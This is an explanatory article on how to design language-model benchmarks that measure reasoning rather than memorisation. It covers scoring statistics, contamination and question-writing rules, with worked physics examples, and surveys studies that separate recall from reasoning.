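# Designing LLM benchmarks that test reasoning rather than memorisation: question design, multi-step problems and verifiable numerical answers

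## The parts of a benchmark question and what a score shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of it. Researchers put every question to the model, grade the replies and report the share it got right. AI companies quote this score when they release a model, and researchers use it to follow progress from year to year. Models are trained on much of the internet, including textbooks, worked solutions and old exams, so a correct answer in science or mathematics may come from solving the problem or from recalling training text that contained it. Much of benchmark design is therefore an effort to write questions that a model can get right only by solving them.

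### One item and its parts

An *item* is one benchmark question together with what a grader needs to mark it. A simple one might read:

> A 2,000-watt kettle heats 1.5 kg of water from 20 °C to 100 °C. The specific heat capacity of water is 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree. Ignore heat losses. How many seconds does this take? Give a single number, to the nearest second.

Most of this is question text. The last sentence is an instruction about the form of the answer, which matters because a program will probably mark it. The model replies with some working and an answer. The working here is short. The water needs 1.5 × 4,186 × 80 = 502,320 joules and the kettle delivers 2,000 joules a second, so the answer is 251 seconds. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out long intermediate working before answering, which can run to pages on a hard item.

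The model should never see the rest of the item. The *reference answer* is the stored answer that graders treat as correct, here 251. The grading rule defines how to compare the model's reply with the reference answer. For example, it might take the last number in the reply and accept it if it is within 1% of the reference answer. That 1% is the *tolerance*, and it allows anything from about 248.5 to 253.5. Scoring only the result, not the working, is called *final-answer grading*. It is easy to apply and requires little judgement, but a model can get the point because two mistakes cancel out, or lose it despite correct physics because it replies "4.19 minutes". If the item's author mistakenly stored 215, every model that calculates the answer correctly also loses the point.

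### Accuracy and its standard error

The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of items a model gets right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 items correctly. Those 100 are only some of the questions the authors could have written, and another 100 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark in just this way, as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions, and takes the standard error from ordinary sampling statistics. For accuracy p on n items:

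SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard error is √0.0021, or about 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from 61% to 79%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. With 1,000 items, a 70% score would have a 95% interval of about 3 points either way.

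The formula assumes that the items are independent. When a benchmark asks many questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage fails them together, and on one such reading test Miller found the correct standard error to be about three times the naive one. The formula also does badly on small benchmarks. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that at 100 items the formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend, among other remedies, the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives reasonable intervals for scores near 0 and 100%. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For 70 out of 100 it runs from 60% to 78%, which is close to the simple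 formula's interval.

### One attempt or many

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item once and fail it the next time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives an example from the research group's set of 48 very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two.

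Averaging over repeated attempts removes some of this luck, but not the part that comes from which items were written for the benchmark. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Making two attempts at every item instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts cuts it by more than two thirds.

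Researchers can also count an item as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds. This measure, known as pass@k, gives much higher scores. A model with a 10% chance of solving an item on each attempt has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) had a contractor run three models 20 times on each of 100 research-level mathematics questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its runs, solved 44 questions at least once, and solved only one all 20 times. A score therefore means little unless readers know how many attempts the model made and how the researchers combined the results. Pass@k also needs answers that are hard to guess, because blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice item has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

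The strictest count requires every attempt to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to elementary tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when every attempt across a family of four related prompts had to be right. The strict count is more useful than pass@k for deciding whether to rely on a model, whereas pass@k shows whether the model can do a task at all.

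### Whether the test measures the ability it names

A precise score is still of little use if the items test the wrong thing. Psychologists, who measure things that can't be observed directly, use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability being tested. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The task also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can reason correctly and still lose points for a multiplication error.

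Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then coded these papers. Of the 445, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions covered a concept with no agreed meaning in the field. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most published comparisons lacked even the simple formula above. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because agreement on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

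A model can score well on benchmarks without having the ability people infer from its scores. In November 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Why memory spoils the reading

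Memorisation is the most awkward threat to the validity of a reasoning test. Suppose the kettle question and its answer had appeared on a homework site that was in a model's training data. The model might then produce 251 without doing any physics, and final-answer grading would give it the same point as a model that had worked the problem out. The difference shows only when the question is changed. If the kettle's power is 2,200 watts, a model that works the problem out will get the correct answer of 228 seconds, while one that has memorised the original answer will probably still give 251.

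People care about benchmark scores mostly because they help predict how a model will do on problems whose answers nobody has written down yet. A correct answer supports that prediction if the model worked it out, but a memorised answer is evidence only that the model will do well on the same question again. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors who cannot agree on what reasoning is should at least state what it is not, such as repeating memorised answers. The distinction is not clean, since solving the kettle problem also requires a remembered formula. Designers can still prefer *application items*, which require choosing known principles and deriving a new result from them, over *recall items*, which can be answered with a stored fact or known result. They can also prevent *contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data.

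### From MMLU to FrontierMath

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that they can no longer be ranked by their scores. Among the benchmarks that shaped the field, MMLU (2020) has some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, many at college level and many close to pure recall. GSM8K and MATH followed in 2021, the first with school word problems and the second with competition mathematics, both with short final answers. In early 2025, Bowyer and colleagues described MMLU and GSM8K as largely saturated. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that even experts from neighbouring fields get wrong, came out in late 2023. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says GPQA took about two years to saturate, which he considers long for a benchmark. The host says most benchmarks saturate within months.

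FrontierMath (2024) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025) were attempts to set questions well beyond what models could answer. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the roughly 300 original FrontierMath problems, each with an answer that a program can check, and Epoch later added a hardest level, Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached 38% with ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so this score is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, but a correction cannot account for a rise of that size.

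Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on both HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, and the hard part of CritPt v2, a test of physics reasoning. Benchmark authors have also begun to use unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them in a form that proof-checking software accepts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Models cannot rely on memory of a published solution to these problems, but there is also no reference answer to grade against, so the method suits only questions whose solutions a machine can verify.

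### Benchmarks in Leipzig

The Leipzig collection shows how quickly hard items with known answers run out. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote its 100 questions between 1 April and 15 May 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop. Each question needed a unique answer that a reader could not guess, and the difficulty was not supposed to come from computation alone. Five current models tried every draft, and contributors could submit a question only if at most three got it right. Stump and colleagues then ran the full set in four rounds.

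| Round (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 7, in 9 configurations | 1 | 91 | 1 |

Within three weeks of the workshop, only two questions remained unsolved. Part of that drop comes from the larger number of attempts. In May, weaker models with 20 tries each had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September. The entry filter also lowered the May scores, because contributors had discarded or rewritten questions that the May models solved easily. Tools made a difference too. The September models could search the web and, with one exception, run code, which the first round did not allow. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter, and 90 with one and a higher effort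 setting.

The questions, though not the answers, had also been public since June, before any of the September models came out, and the papers behind many of the questions are steadily entering the searchable literature. Stump and colleagues expect later models to improve on the set for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and think this may already show in the September results. They therefore regard the dated series of results as their finding, rather than any single score. Even with these caveats, they conclude that using exercise-style questions built on published research has reached its limits for the strongest models.

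### Scores and rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2025) says he thinks researchers have been taking the wrong information from their benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view as being that benchmarking is broken but fixable. Hardt's essay of the same title as the book, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two are much alike, but that rankings do to a surprising degree. The evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers retrained the leading systems from scratch on a deliberately different and messy dataset and got the same order as on the standard one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly separates the ordering of models, the level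 of their scores and the construct behind them, any of which may be valid when the others are not.

Hardt doubts that rankings remain stable for language models. Each model has trained on a different and mostly unknown part of the web, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test to even out their preparation. This is practical for anyone who can retrain the models, but outsiders often cannot retrain the leading commercial ones. In rankings that pool many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

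When a benchmark is nearly saturated, chance alone can decide how models rank. In the September round at Leipzig, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. Both solved the same 81, so Astra alone solved ten and Opus alone solved four. Miller recommends comparing models question by question in this way because both faced the same easy and hard questions, so luck in the difficulty of the questions cancels out. The gap is 6 points and its 95% margin of error is about 7, so the data do not settle which model is better at such questions. Larger comparisons have the same problem. In a re-analysis of one public leaderboard, *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for benchmarks, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

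## Writing questions that require applying knowledge

Writers often turn a recall question into an application question by changing it until memory alone can't supply the answer. The more the original relied on memory, the more they have to change. The table shows four levels, using questions about a probe orbiting a planet. The *gravitational parameter*, μ, is the planet's mass times the gravitational constant, and it measures how strongly the planet pulls.

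| What the solver has to do | Example question | Route to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | How far from Earth's centre is a geostationary orbit? | 42,164 km, from memory |
| Recall a formula and substitute | A planet has μ = 250,000 km³/s². How fast does a probe move in a circular orbit of radius 8,000 km? | √(μ/r) = 5.590 km/s |
| Choose among principles | A probe on an elliptical orbit moves at 7.024 km/s at its closest point, 8,000 km from the planet's centre. How fast does it move at its farthest point, 30,000 km out? | Angular momentum stays constant, so 7.024 × 8,000 / 30,000 = 1.873 km/s |
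| Combine several principles | How much must the probe change its speed in total to move from a circular orbit of 8,000 km to one of 30,000 km? | Two speeds on an ellipse, two on circles, and their differences: 2.448 km/s |

The wording of the circular-orbit question makes the formula obvious. The ellipse question never mentions angular momentum, and a solver who uses the more familiar circular-orbit formula will get it wrong.

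*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses a similar classification, with five types of short science problem: recalling a formula and substituting, converting units, applying a conservation law, reasoning with ratios, and following a two-step chain of causes. All five take three to five steps, so the number of steps doesn't determine the level. A long chain of unit conversions can require no decisions. The researchers also list the knowledge each problem needs, such as formulas and constants, and use the lists to build matched pairs of problems with the same steps but different facts. A writer can also list the knowledge a draft question needs. If the list contains one formula and the rest of the work is arithmetic, the question is still close to recall.

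### One question in two drafts

Suppose a writer wants to test orbital mechanics and starts with this:

> What total change in speed does a Hohmann transfer need to take a satellite from a circular Earth orbit at an altitude of 400 km to geostationary orbit? Ignore any change of orbital plane.

A Hohmann transfer is the standard two-burn route between circular orbits. The first burn puts the satellite on an ellipse that touches both orbits. The second, at the far end of the ellipse, speeds the satellite up so that it stays at the greater distance. The answer, about 3.85 km/s, is a textbook figure, so a model trained on enough text about spaceflight can give it without calculating.

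A solver who does calculate it needs two results. The speed in a circular orbit of radius r is √(μ/r). On an ellipse, conservation of energy gives the speed at distance r from the planet's centre:

v = √( μ(2/r − 1/a) )

Here a is half the long axis of the ellipse. For an ellipse touching orbits of radius r₁ and r₂, a = (r₁ + r₂)/2. The two burns are then:

Δv₁ = √( μ(2/r₁ − 1/a) ) − √( μ/r₁ )

Δv₂ = √( μ/r₂ ) − √( μ(2/r₂ − 1/a) )

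For Earth, μ is 398,600 km³/s², r₁ is 6,778 km and r₂ is 42,164 km. The burns are 2.398 and 1.456 km/s, which add up to 3.854 km/s.

The second draft tests the same physics around a planet that doesn't exist:

> A 900 kg probe is in a circular orbit 8,000 km from the centre of a planet. The planet has a radius of 5,200 km and a gravitational parameter of 250,000 km³/s². The probe must move to a circular orbit in the same plane, 30,000 km from the planet's centre, using two brief engine burns. Each burn acts along the probe's line of motion. What is the smallest possible total change in speed from the two burns? Give a single number in km/s, to three decimal places.

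Now a is 19,000 km, and the same equations give:

Δv₁ = 7.024 − 5.590 = 1.434 km/s

Δv₂ = 2.887 − 1.873 = 1.014 km/s

The correct total is 2.448 km/s, and likely mistakes give clearly different answers. Repeating the textbook figure gives 3.85 km/s, subtracting the two circular speeds gives 2.703 km/s, and mistaking the distances for altitudes and adding the planet's radius to both gives 1.593 km/s.

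The question needs the sentence about the direction of the burns to close a loophole. A sideways burn can turn a probe without changing its speed, although it still uses fuel. If such turns are not counted, the probe can leave the inner orbit at 7.360 km/s, reach 30,000 km at exactly the right speed, and only need turning when it gets there. The total change in speed is then 1.770 km/s, which would be a correct answer to the question as worded, even though its author had missed it.

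The new planet makes the memorised number useless, but textbooks also print the two burn equations. A model that has memorised them can answer the second draft by substituting values. The writer could go further by starting the probe in an elliptical orbit, or by fixing the total speed change and asking how far out the probe can get. Either change forces the solver to rearrange the standard method.

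### The rules and what they block

Inventing or altering a question's setting prevents a model from recalling a stored answer and exposes models that copy a method without checking that it fits. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, many of which the contributors made by altering a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One black-hole problem moves a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper, although the question specified different ones. It did not make this mistake without web access. The laws of physics in a question should still be real, because a question with invented laws tests how well a model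 follows unfamiliar instructions.

The answer should be hard to guess. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, point out that elegant physics results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system, so a model can be right by guessing. They therefore ask for quantities that depend on the details, such as a number with several decimal places or a large integer. When they can't avoid a yes-or-no question, they ask several related ones and give credit only if all the answers are right. Simple questions can have guessable answers by accident. In an *ISOSCI* example, the model must find the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres, and the answer is 1.00 atmosphere, which is an obvious guess.

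A question that doesn't name the relevant principle also tests whether the solver can choose the method. The solver can look up the equations for the "Hohmann transfer" named in the first draft, while the second draft describes only the situation. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) try not to reveal which published work each problem in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* depends on, because models have been trained on far more of the literature than any physicist has read. However, they kept fairly standard notation and acknowledge that familiar symbols may help a model recall a source.

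This rule can easily make a question vague. Chandra and colleagues deliberately kept at least one problem statement terse. After the final runs, they found that two other prompts had not fully specified their conventions, so they had to accept more than one answer. A good item withholds the method but specifies everything else. Zhu and colleagues, for example, state every symbol, convention and unit.

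Supplying constants prevents disagreements unrelated to reasoning. The first draft omits the Earth's radius, so the solver has to remember it. With the equatorial radius of 6,378 km, the total is 3.854 km/s, and with the mean radius of 6,371 km, it is 3.857 km/s. Both answers are right, and a generous tolerance would accept both, but a question that asks for three decimals should not depend on which radius the solver remembers.

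Irrelevant data stop a solver from finding the method by fitting the available numbers together. If a question gives exactly three quantities and a known formula has three inputs, the solver can choose the formula by matching them. In the second draft, the probe's mass and the planet's radius don't affect the answer, which the writer can check by changing them. The extra data must still fit the story, so the planet's radius has to be smaller than that of the inner orbit. When Chandra and colleagues turned algebraic answers into numerical ones, they gave values for irrelevant as well as relevant quantities. Many problems in *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead require the solver to discard physical effects that don't matter and algebraic solutions that make no physical sense.

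If a question is meant to test only application, not recall of the formula, it can supply the formula. However, a single formula printed under a question is a strong hint, which conflicts with the rule about not naming the principle. A formula sheet that includes some formulas the question doesn't need weakens the hint. For the transfer item, the sheet could list formulas for the speed on a circle, the speed on an ellipse, the escape speed and the orbital period. The solver would still have to recognise that the first two are needed and work out how to combine them.

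### Taking questions from textbooks and older tests

Textbooks are the easiest source of questions. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) took 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. It concentrated on problems whose answer is a single number, which are easy to grade and hard to guess. The best model at the time, using tools, scored 43.22% on the text-only problems.

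Many such problems are at the formula level. In one, the model must compare how much energy a body at 298 K emits in blue and red light. The heading names the Planck distribution, the law needed to solve the problem. GPT-4 wrote down the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When it wrote a program instead, it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong place. The arithmetic error is weak evidence of whether a model can choose the right principle, and a current model with a code interpreter would rarely make that error.

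Textbook problems are also likely to be in training data. Wang and colleagues looked for problems that were not readily available online as text, and transcribed them by hand from PDF files. This offers weak protection, because AI companies can extract text from PDFs too. They also collected 103 problems from university exams, which models were less likely to have seen. The best score on the exams was 51.57%, higher than the best score on the textbook problems. Memorising textbook answers would have raised the textbook scores relative to the exam scores, but the exams covered different subjects and may have been easier.

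A second approach is to repair an existing benchmark. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed *MMLU-Pro* to depend less on recall than MMLU. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models got right. They then added problems from a science website and two other benchmarks, including SciBench, and used GPT-4 Turbo to help increase the answer options from four to as many as ten. The final benchmark has 12,032 questions.

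Expert reviewers found 350 wrong answers among the questions from MMLU, along with 1,953 correct options that the benchmark had marked wrong. Among the questions from the website, they found 483 wrong answers and 862 questions that were unusable, for example because they needed a picture.

The main evidence that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than the original MMLU is a comparison of answers with and without written working. Working raised GPT-4o's score by 19% on MMLU-Pro but did not help most models on MMLU. This is a sensible test of the set as a whole, but not of individual questions. The filter selects for difficulty, and eight small models can fail a question about an obscure fact of legal history just as easily as one that needs a hard derivation. The researchers attributed 39% of 120 GPT-4o errors to flawed reasoning and 35% to missing subject knowledge.

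Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong can also exaggerate later progress. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a post by a researcher who blogs as shash42, describes a model that answers 70% of a draft set correctly and then scores zero because only the 30% it missed are kept. If its failures were mostly bad luck, an equally good model would still score about 70% on the remaining questions and would wrongly appear much better. Real failures are not pure luck, so the true effect is smaller, but the Leipzig mathematicians' entry filter lowered the first scores on their benchmark in the same way. Zhu and colleagues avoided choosing problems because one particular model failed them, and Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve.

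### Commissioning new questions

GPQA was an early attempt to have specialists write hard science questions and show that outsiders couldn't look up the answers. David Rein and colleagues collected 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a library of AI tests. Skilled people from outside the field, who were free to search the web, got 34%, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). Guessing among four options would give 25%.

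The gap between 65% and 34% shows that the questions need specialist knowledge that a search can't quickly replace. It doesn't show that they need reasoning, because a specialist, or a model that has read the specialist literature, may simply know the answer. The experts' 65% is also low for a test with definite answers. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* gives the questions an estimated objectivity of 74%, based on expert assessment, so some of the missing 35 points probably reflect faults in the questions. Models have since overtaken the experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions.

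PHYBench relies more on reasoning from shared knowledge. Qiu and colleagues had 178 physics students at Peking University adapt and refine exercises, from high-school to Physics Olympiad level, into problems that need no outside facts. Reviewers read several models' answers to each draft, because a model's misreading can reveal an ambiguous sentence. Then 81 students, 50 of them at gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad, tried the questions and reported anything unclear. Of the 757 questions that had passed review, 500 remained.

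The students averaged 61.9%, while the best model of April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9%. Because the questions required no special knowledge, this gap is better evidence about reasoning than the gap on GPQA. It may slightly overstate the students' advantage, because their own attempts helped decide which questions were kept. Some of the questions described as original began as publicly available problems, though the team excluded any that were easy to find through a search.

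Chung and colleagues wrote TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems at five levels, from easy undergraduate work to research. Almost half were new, and most of the rest came from their own courses and research notes. The levels show where models start to fail. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 97% to 100% of the undergraduate problems and 15% of the research ones. To check whether answers were available online, the researchers gave some of the research problems to OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches at length before answering, and it solved none of them. They also disclose that the solution to one research problem appears, without its steps, in a footnote of a published paper.

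More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's 71 challenges from their own research, and each challenge took over 40 hours on average. A challenge may alter a published result, apply a method to a new system, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. Coordinators sent most drafts back at least three times, and the most complex up to ten times, before other physicists checked the derivations. Despite these checks, expert reviewers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors in 21 of the 56 challenges they examined. GPT-5 scored 5.7% on CritPt unaided, 10.6% with a code interpreter and 12.6% with web search as well.

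Zhu and colleagues conclude from the small gain with web search that the answers can't be looked up. The gain was similarly small on *TheoPhysEval*, where GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems with web access and 46 without. But many of these problems need detailed formulas that are in research papers and not in the question, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the best models have memorised much of the literature and don't need to search. Both conclusions can be true. GPT-5's low scores in 2025 are hard to explain if it had memorised the CritPt answers, while Astra's high score suggests that it remembers the formulas and can also combine them. Comparing scores with and without search therefore tests whether the final answer can be looked up, but gives little evidence of how much of the derivation a model already knows.

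As at Leipzig, original questions have not stayed difficult for long. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the usual recipe of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours is obsolete. It recommends giving up at least one of those features, for example by adding images or setting much longer tasks. Ordinary application questions can still separate weaker models. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 27 of the *TheoPhysEval* problems.

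### Whether any item is free of recall

Even the kettle problem required remembering a formula, and a sceptic can object that all reasoning draws on knowledge in this way, so there is no real distinction between recall and application. Chung and colleagues observe that many new physics papers are fairly straightforward combinations of steps from earlier ones, and that the hard part is understanding the earlier work and recalling it at the right moment. On this view, a test that tried to exclude recall would fail to measure much of what makes someone a good physicist.

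Every item requires some recall, and its level depends partly on who is solving it. In an orbital transfer problem, an aerospace engineer substitutes numbers into the transfer equations, while a first-year student has to derive them. But the writer can still control which knowledge an item assumes and make sure that this knowledge is not itself the answer. A solver who knows the law of gravity still has to work out that the total velocity change is 2.448 km/s.

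Supplying the knowledge is another way to measure how much an ordinary score depends on recall. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), researchers used a strong model to extract individual facts from a reasoning model's working and put them in the prompt. Models without reasoning training that were given these facts did better than reasoning models. However, facts taken from a solution also hint at how to solve the problem, so they helped with more than recall.

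In *A³-Bench*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) had experts label 2,198 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with useful principles and formulas, and with templates for solving similar problems. Supplying both raised the average score of each of the ten models tested. Grok 4 Fast went from 47% to 65%, and the small model Qwen3-4B went from 38% to 59%, moving from sixth place to third. The templates gave away some of the method, so these gains overstate how much forgotten facts had lowered the scores. But the change in ranking matters when choosing a model. The ranking with the knowledge supplied is more relevant if the model will work from a manual or a set of papers. If it will have to find the right principle unaided, the questions should leave the formulas out.

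## Experiments that separate recall from reasoning

A question writer can list the knowledge an item needs, but this doesn't show whether a particular model remembered the answer or worked it out. Researchers have tried to find out with four kinds of experiment. Each compares two sets of results and attributes the difference to recall or to reasoning, which is valid only if nothing else could explain the difference.

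| Experiment | What the researchers compare | What they try to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items | Scores on recall items and on items that need reasoning | The model and the form of the test |
| Supplying the knowledge | Scores with and without the relevant facts in the prompt | The model and the question |
| Matched pairs | Results on two problems from different sciences | The solution procedure |
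| Changed rules | Scores under familiar and unfamiliar rules | The logic of the problem |

### Sorting items

Most science benchmarks mix recall with reasoning. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions in 11 medicine and biology benchmarks into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy groups. One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes blind staggers, a livestock disease. A reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a tractor and is pale and sweating, with constricted pupils and a wheeze. It asks for the best treatment, so the solver has to infer pesticide poisoning from these signs before choosing a drug.

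The benchmarks contain more than 12,000 questions, so the researchers trained a classifier to label each one as testing reasoning or knowledge. They started with PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, and trained it further on MedXpertQA, a benchmark that experts had already labelled this way. People often disagree about which label fits. On 100 questions kept out of the training, the classifier agreed with the existing labels 81% of the time, about as often as medically trained annotators did (79%).

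*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint, used a classifier to sort benchmark questions and put 32.8% of them in the reasoning-heavy group. The share ranged from 4% of PubMedQA to 98% of MedBullets, so the choice of benchmark matters a great deal when measuring medical reasoning. Experts labelled 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 from each of the classifier's groups, and their labels matched the classifier's on 85% of them. If the classifier is wrong about 15% of the time in both groups, the true overall share of reasoning-heavy questions is nearer 38%.

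The classifier may also partly respond to length rather than reasoning. Reasoning-heavy questions tend to be long, and a formula that uses only word count predicts the expert labels 72% of the time. One question that the classifier wrongly labelled reasoning-heavy gives the history and blood results of a woman with signs of diabetes, then asks which test screens for kidney damage. A solver who remembers the standard test can ignore nearly all of these details. Automatic sorting of the French medical questions in *MediQAl* (2025) looks more accurate, as researchers found 72 wrong labels among the 858 they reviewed. However, they seem to have checked existing labels, and people probably disagree less when checking labels than when labelling from scratch.

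Every general-purpose model that Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge-heavy ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 68.9% on the reasoning-heavy group and 77.0% on the knowledge-heavy group. The gap may partly reflect benchmark difficulty, so it doesn't establish that the models remember better than they reason. MedXpertQA, a very hard benchmark on which o4-mini scored only 44%, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones.

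The preprint's scores for each benchmark make it possible to correct for this. If the knowledge-heavy questions had come from the 11 benchmarks in the same proportions as the reasoning-heavy ones, o4-mini would have scored about 69% on both groups. The same correction cuts DeepSeek-R1's gap from 11 points to about 1.5. Within MedXpertQA, o4-mini did slightly better on the reasoning-heavy questions (45.0% against 41.7%). The gap therefore comes mostly from differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. The finding that most of the questions need little reasoning doesn't depend on this gap.

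Sorting also describes the questions rather than how a model answers them, and a model may have memorised the mechanic's case along with its answer. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* tries to get round this by sorting questions according to how models behave on them. The researchers pooled 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks and ran two OpenAI reasoning models on them at low and high reasoning effort. They kept the 1,260 questions that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. A model has the same stored knowledge at both settings, so the extra reasoning should explain the difference. People who examined a sample of the failures attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning and the rest to missing knowledge.

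Some questions pass this filter by luck. A model that gets an item right half the time, whatever its setting, will fail and then succeed in a quarter of such tests. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 had no part in the filtering and high effort still raised its score by 12 points on the selected questions, compared with 3 points on the full collection. A harder problem is that longer working may help a model recall as well as reason, and the same researchers found evidence that it does.

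### Supplying the knowledge

If a model fails because it lacks a fact, giving it the fact should help. The researchers tested this with KRUX, the procedure from the previous section that takes facts from a model's working and puts them in the prompt. These are general facts, such as definitions and mechanisms, and not details of the question. The table shows the GPQA results for two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and for the best versions of each that the researchers had trained on written reasoning.

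| GPQA score (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| With facts from the model's own working | 34.2 | 29.1 |
| With facts from DeepSeek-R1's working | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning-trained version, no added facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning-trained version, with facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5 | 54.7 |

Facts from the model's own working barely change the score, so a list of true statements is not enough to raise it. The best results come from combining DeepSeek-R1's facts with reasoning training. The researchers reviewed the facts extracted from 300 pieces of working and found none that revealed an answer. Without help, Llama scores barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, so its score depends almost entirely on what the researchers add.

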